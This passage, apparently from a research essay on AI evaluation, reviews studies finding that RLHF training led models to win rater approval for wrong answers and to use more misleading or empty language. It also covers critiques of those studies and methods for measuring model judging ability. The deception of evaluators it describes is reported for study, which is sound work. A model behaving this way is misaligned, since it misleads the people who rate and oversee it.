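| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved correctness, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Raters also spent at least as much time on the answers given after training.

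In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that serious bugs made the training unrealistic. In the passage experiments, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained usually saw too little of it to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore earn a higher reward by sounding convincing but not by reading more carefully. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general-preference reward and switched to a newer model, training made the answers more accurate. They didn't repeat the human ratings or test fixes in the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with too little time to check a long text.

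This criticism makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but the raters still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. How well people judge one set of answers can therefore be a poor guide to how well they will judge answers from a model trained to win approval.

Later work supports part of the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In one of its tests, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common. However, an increase in misleading language doesn't show how many more wrong answers people would accept.

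None of these experiments gave raters a model's verdicts. Suppose raters reject 35 percent of wrong answers on their own, about the rate in the first row after training, and a model rejects 80 percent. If they follow the model on a random half of the answers, they will reject 57.5 percent. If they follow it mainly when it approves an answer, they may gain nothing. To find out whether a model's verdicts or critiques help, researchers should have people judge the same answers with and without them, and report how many right and wrong answers people accept. In the 2022 experiment, critiques helped people find more planted flaws, but this test should also include answers trained to win the raters' approval.

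### Gaps of zero or less

A model that judges poorly in a test may only need a better prompt or more training, so its score is a lower bound on how well it could judge. Liu and colleagues measured how closely Qwen3-14B's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 41.7 with an ordinary prompt, 60.9 with written criteria for each request, 87.8 after fine-tuning, and 89.7 with both the criteria and fine-tuning.

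Some of this improvement came from gpt-oss-120b rather than from ability Qwen3-14B already had. gpt-oss-120b wrote the criteria and supplied the scores for fine-tuning, so Qwen3-14B was partly learning that model's preferences. The experiment shows what training can add, but not how much Qwen3-14B could have done without it.

Several failed prompts don't prove inability either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the researchers tried to improve a judge of code quality with stricter definitions, limits on scores and instructions to check its reasoning, but none of these raised its performance above a certain level. When they then had it write its reasons before its score, exact agreement with expert labels rose by 9.3 points to 51.85 percent. The test used only 54 collections of code, so the gain amounts to five more matches, and some of it could be luck because they made so many attempts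 on the same examples.

A better prompt may improve generation as well as judging, so the gap itself isn't a lower bound. In the constrained writing task, clearer instructions improved generation and left less room for a judge to help. A developer who improves only the judging prompt could therefore find a gap that disappears once the model gets equally good instructions for answering.

A gap of zero can also result from nearly identical answers, or from repeated self-training that has already achieved the gains the judge could provide. A model may also have information about correctness that its verdicts don't reflect, as the probe experiments suggested.

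No experiment can rule out a better way to elicit a model's judgement, but researchers can make it more plausible that the model can't judge well. They should first confirm that a perfect judge would have improved the same answers. They can then try different prompts and fine-tune the model on increasing numbers of marked answers, testing it on new questions each time. If its judgement stops improving near chance, while the same training works on a task where the model is known to judge well, poor training becomes a less likely explanation. A report that the 95 percent interval excluded any gain above two points after 10,000 training examples, for example, would be much more informative than a single test that found no gap.
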